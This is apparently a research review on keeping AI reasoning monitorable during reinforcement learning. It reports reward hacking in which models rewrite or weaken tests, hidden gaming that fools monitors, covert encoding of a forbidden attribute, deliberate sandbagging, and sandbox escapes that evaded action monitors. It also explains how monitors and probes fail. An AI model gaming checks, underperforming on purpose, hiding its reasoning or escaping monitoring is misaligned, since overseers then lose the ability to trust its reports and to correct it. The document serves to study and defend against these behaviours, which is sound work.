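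- naturalness, or whether the reasoning reads like ordinary language
- faithfulness, or whether it reflects what led to the answer
- detection, or how well monitors catch misbehavior
- uplift, or how much the reasoning helps them do so

The abstract of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which found that none of the three disclosed every indicator on the list. Each indicator had been reported by at least one leading developer, however, so none seems impractical to disclose. The November version of the proposal also calls for a repeat audit with deeper access, by evaluators working inside the companies or by an independent verification organization. That would help with evidence like the assurances OpenAI staff gave Redwood, which they couldn't support in public.

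Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) proposes that companies share evidence on how architecture and training methods affect monitorability. Its main concern is new architectures that let models reason, or communicate with each other, through internal numbers instead of text.

The indicators in the disclosure proposal don't include the amount of training in which a grader could read the reasoning. I think developers should report that too, because in Redwood's scenario the monitorability score stays flat while the rare admissions disappear. Along with the share of exposed rollouts, outsiders would need to know how strongly the reasoning affected the reward and roughly how many rollouts the run contained. If the size of the run has to stay secret, an outside auditor could do the calculation and publish only the conclusion.

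## Removing the behavior without penalizing the reasoning

Developers have several ways to remove the behavior behind an unwanted reasoning pattern without grading the chain of thought. They can fix the task so that gaming it no longer earns a reward, whether or not the model writes down a plan. They can also train the model to admit what it did, or stop later rewards from reinforcing the steps that set up an exploit.

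### Repairing tasks and demonstrations

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where a flawed reward is very easy to fix. The model must combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target. It returns one file with the problem and its expression, and another with the test. The flawed reward runs the returned test file, so the model can rewrite the test or change the target to something easier. A sound reward evaluates the expression against the original numbers and target.

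The team trained models on the flawed reward to see what they would do. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote the test file in nearly all of its hacks. A 3-billion-parameter model changed the target in all of its hacks and left the test file alone. Locking the test file would have stopped only the larger model, whereas the sound reward defeats both tricks. A good repair makes the reward measure the intended result, which takes more thought than blocking known tricks.

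Demonstrations need the same care. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed its own test. Fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%) were hacks. Six of eight models hadn't learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, but after this fine-tuning, two of those six peaked at hacking rates of 80–90%. Checking the demonstrations with the sound reward would have caught all the hacks without anyone reading the reasoning.

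### Using a monitor to find faults

Real tasks rarely come with an exact check, so developers need help finding loopholes. A monitor that would make a poor penalty can be very useful for this. Suppose a model games a task in 1,000 rollouts and the monitor notices each case with a probability of only 1%. The chance that it flags at least one is

$$1-0.99^{1000}>99.99\%$$

Someone can then read the flagged rollout and repair the task, which takes the reward away from all 1,000. If the same monitor were used to apply a penalty, it would lower the average reward for gaming by only 1% of the penalty. No rollout gets a higher reward by avoiding a flag if people use the flags only to decide what to read.

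This works only if the monitor's misses are somewhat random. If the monitor always misses one kind of gaming, that kind will remain after every round of repairs, as Korbak and colleagues warned.

The reasoning may also contain nothing to flag. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* presents TRACE, a method that looks for rewards the model could have earned with too little of its reasoning. TRACE makes the model answer from only part of its reasoning, as Zhai and colleagues did to measure padding, and plots the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept. The score is the area under this curve, which is about 0.9 if the model could have earned the reward after a tenth of its reasoning and about 0.1 if it needed nine tenths.

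In one test, the researchers disguised the answer as a problem number in about a quarter of the mathematics questions. Once the model had learned to exploit this, they sorted its responses into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished them. The language model identified the problem numbers. It didn't find the loophole when they grouped the responses by a monitor's verdicts on the reasoning instead.

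Padding also raises the score, so someone still has to check the suspicious tasks. The researchers expect that if the score were used as a penalty, a model would learn to game the task in a way that succeeds only after the full chain of thought.

If nobody can repair a task, the developer can discard it. In the K2-Horizon audit, discarding the 10 tasks with flagged runs would remove about a ninth of the set. It would also remove any gaming of those tasks that the judge had missed.

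### Filtering rollouts by what the reasoning says

Keeping the task and dropping only the flagged rollouts may look like a milder version of the same thing, but it brings back some of the pressure to hide. Take the earlier example in which 59% of rollouts are honest and earn 0.5, 40% game the tests openly, and 1% game them without saying so and earn 0.9. If a filter removes all the open gaming, the remaining rollouts average about 0.51. Their advantages compare with those under a penalty of 0.8 as follows:

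| Rollout | Penalty | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | +0.12 | −0.01 |
| Open gaming | −0.18 | no update |
| Hidden gaming | +0.52 | +0.39 |

The filter reinforces hidden gaming somewhat less than the penalty does, but it no longer discourages open gaming or favors honest work.

Filtering demonstrations has a similar effect. Suppose 12 of 1,000 demonstrations are gamed, and the reasoning in 8 of them mentions the gaming. A filter that checks the reasoning removes those 8 and leaves 4 whose reasoning doesn't mention it. The new model is trained on fewer gamed demonstrations, but all the remaining ones teach concealment. A filter that checks only the result avoids this.

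### Comparing interventions under one setup

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared penalties with filtering in the same coding environment. They trained Qwen3-4B ten times with each method. The model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, but it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. It wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors used only its output or its internal activations.

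Without a monitor, all ten runs learned to overwrite the tests. Most runs still did when either a language-model judge or a probe on the activations penalized it. Under the judge's penalty, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and some hacks printed "All tests passed!" Models can therefore learn to mislead a monitor even when it has no reasoning to read.

Simulated monitors whose mistakes were random did as well as or better than the real ones, even at 70% accuracy. A model can't learn to exploit random mistakes, so only the average reward matters. If a flag costs 3 points and the monitor is right 90% of the time, hacking earns

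$$3.5-0.9\times3=0.8$$

An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns $0.5+0.35\times3-0.1\times3=1.25$. A real judge may start out equally accurate, but its mistakes follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

Filtering out rollouts the probe flagged stopped the model from shifting its activations to evade the probe, but some runs still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Filtering by the judge's verdicts gave no benefit. Larger penalties suppressed more hacking, but with the strongest graded penalty from the probe, 40% of runs ended up producing only incorrect answers that scored well with the probe.

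*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* compares more kinds of intervention on a version of the *Countdown-Code* task. Its own method, GRAFT, adds two small sets of neurons to the model. If a monitor flags a rollout, that rollout updates only one set, while other rollouts update both. After training, the developer deletes the set that learned from the flagged rollouts. The monitor never changes a reward, so the model gets no extra reward for avoiding it.

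The monitor in this experiment could detect only hacks that replaced the test with a trivial one. When trained with a penalty, Qwen3-8B stopped doing this but removed a constraint from the test in about 26% of rollouts, so the monitor would have reported no hacking. With GRAFT, hacking fell to nearly zero after the deletion, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training.

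Two other methods reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. Inoculation prompting uses a prompt that encourages the hack during training, then removes that prompt afterwards. Preventative steering similarly adds a hacking direction to the model's activations. In a variant where only half of the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

GRAFT can fail if the model games every rollout, because training then has no honest work to reinforce. Some useful skill may also end up in the deleted neurons, and undetected hacks may survive if they have little in common with the detected ones. The researchers deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties fail, so the comparison doesn't show how often penalties fail in practice.

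### Making honest work more likely to succeed

Wong and colleagues also varied how hard the problems were. The model initially solved 20% of the standard set and 49% of an easier one. Only 60% of unmonitored runs learned to hack on the easier set, compared with all of them on the standard set, and hacking appeared about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems probably kept some runs from learning to hack rather than just delaying it.

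GRPO's normalization helps explain this. If 3 of 16 answers are right and another is a successful hack, the hack gets an advantage of $+1.73$. If 8 are right and another is a hack, the hack gets only $+0.88$. When more answers are right, the first few hacks are therefore reinforced less, and more of the update reinforces correct answers.

The order of the problems also affects hacking. *SimHack* (2026) predicts when hacking will begin under a given training recipe, using a simulator built on data from 33 recipes. It found that going from easy to hard problems makes hacking worse. A developer who starts with easy problems to discourage hacking may lose the benefit once training reaches the hard ones. Choosing a better order and identifying risky prompts in advance delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6%, but a delay helps only if training ends or somebody fixes the task before hacking begins.

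For two other tasks, Wong and colleagues combined easier problems with a more sensitive monitor and a stronger judge. This reduced agreement with a patient's wrong diagnosis by 23 percentage points compared with no monitor, and invented facts in biographies by 86 points. The version with a probe reduced invented facts by only 9 points. They conclude that monitoring can't replace careful design of the environment, and that no method fully removed hacking without hurting performance.

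### Training models to mention an exploit

Verbalization fine-tuning is meant to make a model's use of loopholes visible, on the assumption that some loopholes will survive. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". They found cases where the cue changed the model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Another model then took the reasoning produced when the same question was asked without the cue, and edited it to acknowledge the cue and end in the cued answer.

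The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these examples using two kinds of cue. It then applied reinforcement learning with seven kinds, rewarding the wrong answer whenever a cue pointed to it. The results below are for the five kinds not used in fine-tuning.

| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Followed the cue | Admitted it when it did | Undetected hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% or more | 11% | 88% |
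| Training to ignore cues | 99% or more | 1% | 99% |
| Training to admit cues | 99% or more | 94% | 6% |

Training the model to ignore cues worked at first but eventually made things worse. Because following cues was rewarded, the model soon learned to follow them again, and now it almost never mentioned them. Training it to admit when it followed cues did not conflict with the reward, because a hack receives the same reward whether or not the model discloses it.

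The admission rate rose from 43% after fine-tuning to 94% during reinforcement learning, although training did not directly reward admissions. One likely reason is that rollouts that discuss the cue follow it more often, and so earn the reward more often. The policy gradient then reinforces the discussion along with the answer. A penalty on admissions would reverse this effect.

The method doesn't reduce gaming. By the end, the model also mentioned cues almost every time, and its statements had become less informative, often noting only that there was a hint and not what the model would otherwise have answered. The cues were simple and similar to one another, and following them took no real reasoning. Turpin and colleagues warn that when exploits are complicated, teaching a model to discuss hacks might lead it to find some it would otherwise have missed.

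One suggestion is to use the admissions to repair the reward and then retrain the model. This is safer than penalizing the admitted hacks. The method differs from rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer because it teaches the model to disclose one kind of influence.

### Rewarding an honest report afterwards

A developer can also ask the model for a report after it finishes the task. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half of them, the model answers a factual question wrongly and then admits it when asked. They tested the fine-tuned model on agent tasks where the system prompt gave it a goal and told it to keep that goal secret. In one task, the model had to plan a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside address.

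Before the training, the model always denied having a secret goal. Afterwards it reliably admitted having one, and its answers could be used to detect secret goals with an F1 score of 0.98. It also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. But it still pursued the goals as successfully as before. The goals came from instructions in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would report a habit it learned from a flawed reward. The training also deliberately taught the model to make factual mistakes, which a developer wouldn't want in a product.

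*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI reinforcement learning method in which a model completes its task and then writes a "confession", which lists what a good answer required and whether its answer complied. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. The model keeps its reward for the task even if it admits to gaming the task.

One argument for confessions is that an honest one is easier to produce than a convincing lie, and easier to check than the original answer. In one experiment, a model had to write sentences of specified lengths for a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge increasingly accepted them. The same weak judge also graded the model's confessions, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%.

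The model needs to keep its task reward when it admits a hack. Suppose a confession earns 1 point if the judge accepts it, and the judge accepts 90% of honest confessions and 50% of false ones. Honesty then earns 0.9 points on average and lying earns 0.5. If the developer also subtracts more than 0.4 points for every admitted hack, lying earns more than honesty.

Confessions work even for models that write no chain of thought, and developers can train them in every environment because the judge needs no answer key. But a confession comes after any harm is done, and a model may not report problems that nobody asked about. Models also confess less reliably when they are confused than when they knowingly break a rule. In many of OpenAI's tests of whether a hint had influenced an answer, a monitor that used confessions did worse than one that read the chain of thought.

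### Approving each action without waiting for the result

Some exploits take several steps, none of which looks bad by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it:

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\dots$$

The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace this sum with

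$$G_t=r_t^{I}+r_t^{A}$$

Here $r_t^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r_t^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognizes in advance as sensible.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on their correctness but not their coverage. Suppose simple and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and the code then earns 1.0 with the simple tests and 0.6 with the thorough ones. With $\gamma=1$, ordinary training credits simple tests with 1.9 and thorough ones with 1.5. MONA credits both with 0.9, so the model has no reason to weaken the tests to make the code easier to write.

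The results matched this reasoning. Across ten runs, ordinary training produced simple tests and high measured rewards, but the code did badly on better, held-out tests. Training with MONA produced lower measured rewards but better code.

A second experiment is closer to penalizing visible reasoning. The model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized mentions of nationality, but in the data nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. Ordinary training led the model to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions, because the summary got no credit for the later reward.

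The penalty itself made little difference. When Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, rewarding mentions of nationality, the ordinarily trained model still encoded nationality covertly. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it explored during training.

MONA fails if the approval depends on what actually happens next. When approval was based on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary, the covert encoding returned. MONA therefore can't use step scores from sampled continuations, such as those in *Math-Shepherd*, or show the judge whether the agent succeeded, as DM-PRM does.

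The method can't prevent an exploit that takes a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected test answers. It also loses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the models of January 2025, because they thought the risks were too limited to justify the loss of performance. Agents now work on much longer tasks, which give them more room for multi-step exploits, but the published experiments with language models had only two steps.

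### Choosing by type of pattern

| Pattern | What to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Padding or mixed languages | Direct penalty | Losing useful deliberation |
| False steps that lower the reward | Step scores alongside the outcome reward | The model exploits the scorer |
| Gaming through a known loophole | Repair or discard the task | Other loopholes remain |
| Gaming through unknown loopholes | Honest reports and a monitor that never affects the reward, then repair | The model may not know or mention what it did |
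| Setting up an exploit over several actions | Approval of each action in advance | Weaker performance |
| Excuses for unsafe answers | Reward safe final answers, including after a bad start | The excuses may remain in the reasoning |

Direct step penalties are still simpler when the text itself is the problem, a program or reliable scorer can recognize it in any wording, and the outcome reward doesn't favor it. Padding and mixed languages usually meet all three conditions. For example, a developer can detect repeated sentences without needing honest reports from the model, and there is no loophole to repair.

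False steps in mathematics are slightly harder to remove because scorers miss some of them, but the outcome reward, like the penalty, generally discourages them. If the model rarely finds the right step by itself, it can be trained on a corrected step instead.

Unjustified leaps to a right answer fall in between. If the model has memorized the answers to some problems, replacing those problems with new ones removes the reward for leaping. If the developer wants a readable proof, the written steps are part of the product, so it makes sense to grade them. The grading should apply to the solution the user sees, though it may still put some pressure on the chain of thought.

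## Checking whether the behavior stopped or only its mention

Suppose a coding agent games the tests in 40% of its rollouts and always writes down its plan, so the monitor flags 40% of rollouts. After training with a penalty on such plans, the monitor flags 2%. The agent may now game the tests in only 2% of rollouts, with the monitor catching every case, or it may still game them in 35%, with the monitor catching about 6% of cases ($0.35\times0.06\approx0.02$). The flag rate is the rate of gaming multiplied by the share of it that the monitor catches, and the penalty can lower either one.

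To tell whether the behavior fell or only its mention did, the developer needs a measure of behavior that doesn't depend on the reasoning. For example, the developer can take 20 rollouts that the monitor didn't flag and examine only the code. If gaming fell to 2%, none of the 20 will be gamed. If it is still at 35%, about a third of them will be, and the chance of finding none is only 0.03%. Detecting a smaller gap requires more rollouts. If the agent games 5% of rollouts and the monitor catches two fifths of those, the developer has to examine about 100 unflagged rollouts for a 95% chance of finding a gamed one.

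### Hidden tests of behavior

It is harder to decide from the code alone whether a rollout is gamed. The best tool is a set of tests that the agent never sees and that don't affect its reward, like the hidden third test in Anwar and colleagues' Python task. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may have special-cased the visible inputs, or it may have an unintentional bug, so someone should read a sample of the failures.

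If the loophole is a leaked answer, the developer can replace it with a wrong one, as *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* does. The model will then give the wrong answer if it copies, but not if it solves the problem. Removing the leak is a weaker test, because a model that usually copies might solve the problem when it has nothing to copy.

Impossible tasks are also useful, since any success on them must come from gaming the test. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* includes tasks that require unachievable running times or impossibly short code, sometimes with an explicit instruction not to cheat. These tasks show whether the agent will game a test when honest work can't succeed, but not how often it games ordinary tasks, where honest work can.

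Hidden tests miss any trick that also passes them. The agent may also behave better when it suspects an evaluation. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of rounds. Part of the audit should therefore use ordinary rollouts and run the hidden tests on the code afterwards, so that the prompt is no different from usual.

### A monitor that training never used

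During training, the policy may have learned the blind spots of the monitor that penalized it. A second monitor, with different instructions and preferably from another model family, is less likely to share them. Running this second monitor both with and without access to the reasoning is useful because innocent-sounding reasoning can mislead the monitor.

*A False Average* (2026) tested this with hacks whose reasoning had been rewritten to look harmless. It measures detection by AUC, the probability that a random hack gets a higher suspicion score than a random honest solution, so guessing gives 0.5. A held-out monitor scored 0.62, while a monitor given only the actions scored 0.73. Among the hacks with innocent reasoning, the monitor caught 20 of the 21 that touched the grader. It gave the 4 that never touched the grader an average suspicion score of 0.10 out of 1.

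Reading only the actions and final answer isn't completely safe either. While monitoring its training runs, OpenAI found a few cases where text in the agent's final response, apparently written to fool a reward model, fooled the monitor. If the versions of the monitor disagree about a rollout, a person should look at it.

### Tasks outside the training set

Since obfuscation can spread to held-out tasks, the developer should repeat both checks on tasks not used in training. The choice of tasks matters a lot. In one experiment in *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini with a reward that discouraged it from mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Monitorability dropped on only one of the 13 evaluations, the impossible coding tasks, and the drop was small. OpenAI suspects the effect was weak because the three topics rarely came up in training.

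OpenAI rewarded another model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The model's monitorability fell drastically, mostly because it wrote much less. Later in training, its chain of thought sometimes consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel".

Almost any broad set of tests would have caught the second model, but catching the first required tasks likely to elicit the specific behavior the penalty targeted. A developer who penalizes a model for planning to game unit tests should test it on new coding tasks with other kinds of loopholes, as well as some unrelated tasks.

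### A copy trained without the penalty

Parts of training other than the penalty also affect monitorability. During reinforcement learning of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, OpenAI saw average monitorability rise early and then mostly stay level, though it dipped considerably midway for Codex Max. The changes largely followed the length of the reasoning. Someone who compared a model only with its earlier checkpoint would attribute changes like these to the penalty.

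The developer should therefore train a second copy from the same checkpoint, on the same tasks and for the same number of steps, but without the penalty. Suppose the penalized agent games 35% of rollouts. If the copy games 60%, the penalty prevented a good deal of gaming, even though it also ruined the monitor. If the copy games 36%, nearly all of the drop in flags comes from concealment.

Each version needs several training runs, because runs with the same settings can produce either an honest model or one that hides the behavior. The comparison also can't reveal a fault that both versions inherited, such as habits learned from an earlier model whose reasoning a grader had accidentally seen.

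### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

Hidden tests measure how often the agent games. OpenAI's evaluations measure how well a monitor can tell what the model did, using three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests change the prompt and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. In one test, a medical question either includes or omits the patient's own diagnosis.
- Process tests use problems with only a few routes to the answer. Experts list the routes in advance, and when the model gets the answer right, the monitor should find one of them in the reasoning.
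- Outcome-property tests use tasks where the result reveals the behavior, such as the impossible coding tasks.

The score is

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor flags, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of other cases that it leaves alone. Xiong and colleagues used the same kind of product. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25. In the opening example, the score is 1 if gaming fell to 2% and about 0.06 if it is still at 35%.

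OpenAI chose g-mean² over the more common F1 because F1 changes with how frequent the behavior is. A monitor with a TPR and TNR of 0.99 has an F1 of 0.99 if half of all rollouts are gamed, but 0.66 if 1% are. A penalty that reduced gaming this much would therefore seem to have damaged the monitor if F1 were used. The g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases.

Intervention tests need a more complicated version, because nobody can tell whether the hint influenced any one answer. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be how often the model gives the hinted answer with and without the hint. At least a share $(p_1-p_0)/p_1$ of the hinted answers must be due to the hint. If the monitor flags a share $m$ of them, then

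$$\text{TPR}_{\text{mc}}=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{m\,p_1}{p_1-p_0}\Big),\qquad \text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}_{\text{mc}}\sqrt{\text{TNR}_1\,\text{TNR}_0}$$

$\text{TNR}_1$ covers cases where the model saw the hint and answered differently, and $\text{TNR}_0$ covers cases without the hint.

This version can be too lenient. In OpenAI's example, a model guesses among four options without the hint, so $p_0$ is 0.25. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so $p_1$ is 0.85. The minimum share is $0.60/0.85$, or 71%, but the hint caused 94% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers gets the maximum sensitivity score while missing a quarter of the influenced ones. Open-ended questions reduce the problem because a model rarely arrives at the hinted answer by chance.

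### When too little gaming is left to measure

If a penalty works, the agent rarely games anything, so the developer has few gamed rollouts on which to test the monitor. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) omits the score for process and outcome-property tests when there are fewer than three positive cases. Three is a very low bar, because a monitor that catches only 37% of gaming still has a 5% chance of catching all three cases.

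For intervention tests, they leave out the score if fewer than 10% of the problems show a positive effect. Even with this cutoff, chance can produce a false alarm. In one training run, monitorability on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) seemed to drop late in training. By then the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the test was counting ordinary wrong answers as sandbagging that the monitor had missed.

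Guan and colleagues fixed this by splitting the samples. Each problem had 30 samples with the intervention and 30 without. The researchers used 60% of each group to test whether the intervention had a real effect, requiring the estimate to exceed 1.96 standard errors. They computed the score only from the remaining 40%. Too few problems passed this test after about step 600, so the apparent drop disappeared from the results.

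A developer who runs out of gamed rollouts can produce more by giving the agent impossible tasks or instructing it to game a test. But instructed gaming may look different from what the agent does by choice, since the agent has no obvious reason to hide what it was told to do.

### Scoring legibility and coverage

A monitor can fail because the chain of thought omits the relevant information or because it presents that information in a form the monitor can't interpret. A judge model can score coverage and legibility separately, for example from 0 to 4. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer the text contains, and legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text.

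Coverage shouldn't require every trivial step. Guan and colleagues point out that a model multiplying long numbers needn't write that $2\times2=4$, because the monitor can fill in that step. But coverage should score low when a model writes a program full of special cases and its reasoning contains only "handle the inputs".

These scores can give an early warning without any gamed rollouts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested the model and found its reasoning more compressed than that of earlier OpenAI models and more often unclear, though still generally understandable. The institute also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible in later turns of a long task, so the judge should score late turns as well as early ones.

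High scores don't rule out deception, because a cover story can be easy to follow and contain everything needed to justify the answer, as Anwar and colleagues' penalized mathematics runs showed.

### Reading the model's activations

A model's internal activations may still contain information that its text no longer does. A linear probe takes the list of numbers $h$ that the model computes at some token and estimates the probability of gaming as

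$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

The developer fits the weights $w$ and $b$ on rollouts with known labels, ideally from hidden tests, and leaves the model itself unchanged.

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (ICML 2026) trained open models with a reward that combined task performance with a text monitor's verdict. The models could earn the reward honestly in one environment, based on short programming problems, but only by hacking in another. They learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to hack. Probes on the activations behind the reasoning still had high recall after the models had fooled the monitor.

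High recall is useful only with few false alarms, since a probe that flags everything also has perfect recall. *A False Average* used AUC, which accounts for both, but its probes read the activations of stand-in monitors instead of the policy's. Probes on two such monitors scored 0.94 and 0.98, compared with 0.57 and 0.69 for the monitors' own verdicts. *A False Average* doesn't establish the cause of this gap. One possibility is that the monitors detected the hacks internally, but the innocent reasoning changed their verdicts.

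The probe may instead have learned to recognize the style of rewritten reasoning. Given only the actions, the smaller probe scored 0.78, so most of its advantage came from the reasoning. A developer can test for this by rewriting the reasoning of honest solutions in the same way and checking whether the probe flags them. The probe also needs testing on kinds of gaming that weren't in its training data.

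### Measuring reasoning effort

TRACE, the method in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* that cuts a model's reasoning short and makes it answer, can also detect gaming in individual rollouts. It flags a rollout if the model could have earned the reward earlier in its reasoning than the untrained model typically could. For mathematics problems, it estimates the reward at each cutoff by sampling five answers.

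This works even when the written reasoning looks sound to a text monitor. In one setting, the checker accepted any negative number. The model worked through a counting problem, got 115,200, and added a minus sign at the end. But when TRACE cut the reasoning short, models that had learned this trick were already giving negative answers.

In tests where the prompt leaked the answer, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter text monitor. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the text monitor scored below 0.1.

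TRACE relies on gaming a task being easier than solving it honestly, so a hack that takes as much reasoning as a real solution won't stand out. TRACE also can't score a model that writes no reasoning, which happened with the smallest model in one programming setting. The threshold can go out of date, because a model that has improved at the task may also reach honest answers sooner. Comparing scores on the same tasks with the loophole open and closed would be safer than comparing with the untrained model.

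### When a check becomes a training signal

All these checks work better if the policy hasn't learned to pass them. If the developer adds the unused monitor to the reward, its verdicts lose much of their value as evidence. The same is true of probes and TRACE scores. A reward for coverage or legibility would favor convincing explanations, whether or not they were true.

Hidden tests are the exception. Adding sound ones to the reward fixes it, since the agent then has to write a program that works more generally. The developer still needs new hidden tests for the next check.

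A check can also influence training without entering the reward. Suppose a developer repeats training until a run passes a check that wrongly passes 5% of bad runs. Over ten bad runs, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{10}$, about 40%. Choosing the checkpoint with the fewest flags has a similar effect, because it favors checkpoints that hide gaming as much as those that have stopped gaming.

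### More reasoning without writing

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that checks that read the chain of thought are becoming less dependable. One reason is that models are getting better at reasoning without writing, which Wang and colleagues link to better pretraining. The GPT-6 Astra system card estimates that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the competition problems that take people 30.9 minutes. That is lower than the 40 minutes mentioned earlier, but higher than the 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's figure may still be too high if its training data included similar problems.

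Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical blog post that quotes the system card, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less, without being told to hide anything. Some of its successful attacks contained no reasoning text.

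A monitor that also saw the actions caught every one of those attacks, but monitoring actions has limits too. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escapes Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all rounds, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

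Astra still couldn't hide reasoning that it needed. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve mathematics problems while working on software, using problems that took it at least 1,000 tokens. A monitor with access to everything always noticed. OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that an agent could work out the details of a hack in notes that look like ordinary engineering. The mathematics test doesn't rule this out, because its monitor was looking for any irrelevant mathematics, which is easier to spot than a hack planned in such notes.

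Sandbagging could also distort the test I suggested earlier, which estimates how much reward hidden gaming earns by running the model with its reasoning switched off. If the model sandbagged on that test, the estimate would be too low. When Astra was told to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions without getting caught, it did so, and a monitor reading its reasoning detected this less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly every time for Sol.

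### A sample acceptance table

The table below is for the coding agent from the opening example. The thresholds are illustrations, and no experiment has validated them.

| Check | Accept if | Failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests on 1,000 ordinary rollouts | At most 20 are gamed | The gaming continues |
| Unused monitor on 30 gamed rollouts | It flags all 30 | The agent hides its gaming |
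| Held-out tasks | Gaming and detection match the training tasks | The fix is narrow, or hiding has spread |
| Three runs with the penalty and three without | Every penalized run games less, and average g-mean² falls by at most 0.05 | Chance, or a penalty that damaged monitoring |
| Legibility and coverage | Both stay within 0.3 points of the unpenalized copies | The reasoning has become less informative |
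| Probe on activations | It flags no more rollouts than the hidden tests do | Undetected gaming, or a poor probe |
| Reasoning effort | Scores are the same with the loophole open and closed | The agent uses an unwritten shortcut |

Failing the first check should be decisive, because good results on the others can't make up for continued gaming. The gamed rollouts for the second check can come from impossible tasks. If the monitor flags all 30 of 30 gamed rollouts, the developer can be 95% confident that its true detection rate is above 90%. If it misses one, the developer needs 46 rollouts in total to support the same claim.

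During training, the developer should run the hidden tests and the monitor at regular intervals, and stop if the monitor's flags fall at two checks in a row while gaming on the hidden tests doesn't. Training should then resume from the last checkpoint where the two measures agreed. If the developer instead improved the monitor and continued from a later checkpoint, the model would already have learned to hide its gaming.

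Checking should continue after early success, because gaming can return in hidden form, as it did in Anwar and colleagues' Python runs. If the developer plans to train for 1,000 steps, at least one trial run should go well beyond that.

The developer should also decide in advance how many penalized runs to try, perhaps three, and use fresh hidden tests for each. If every run ends in hidden gaming, the developer should repair or discard the tasks. If neither is possible, the developer should drop the penalty and use the monitor only to observe.
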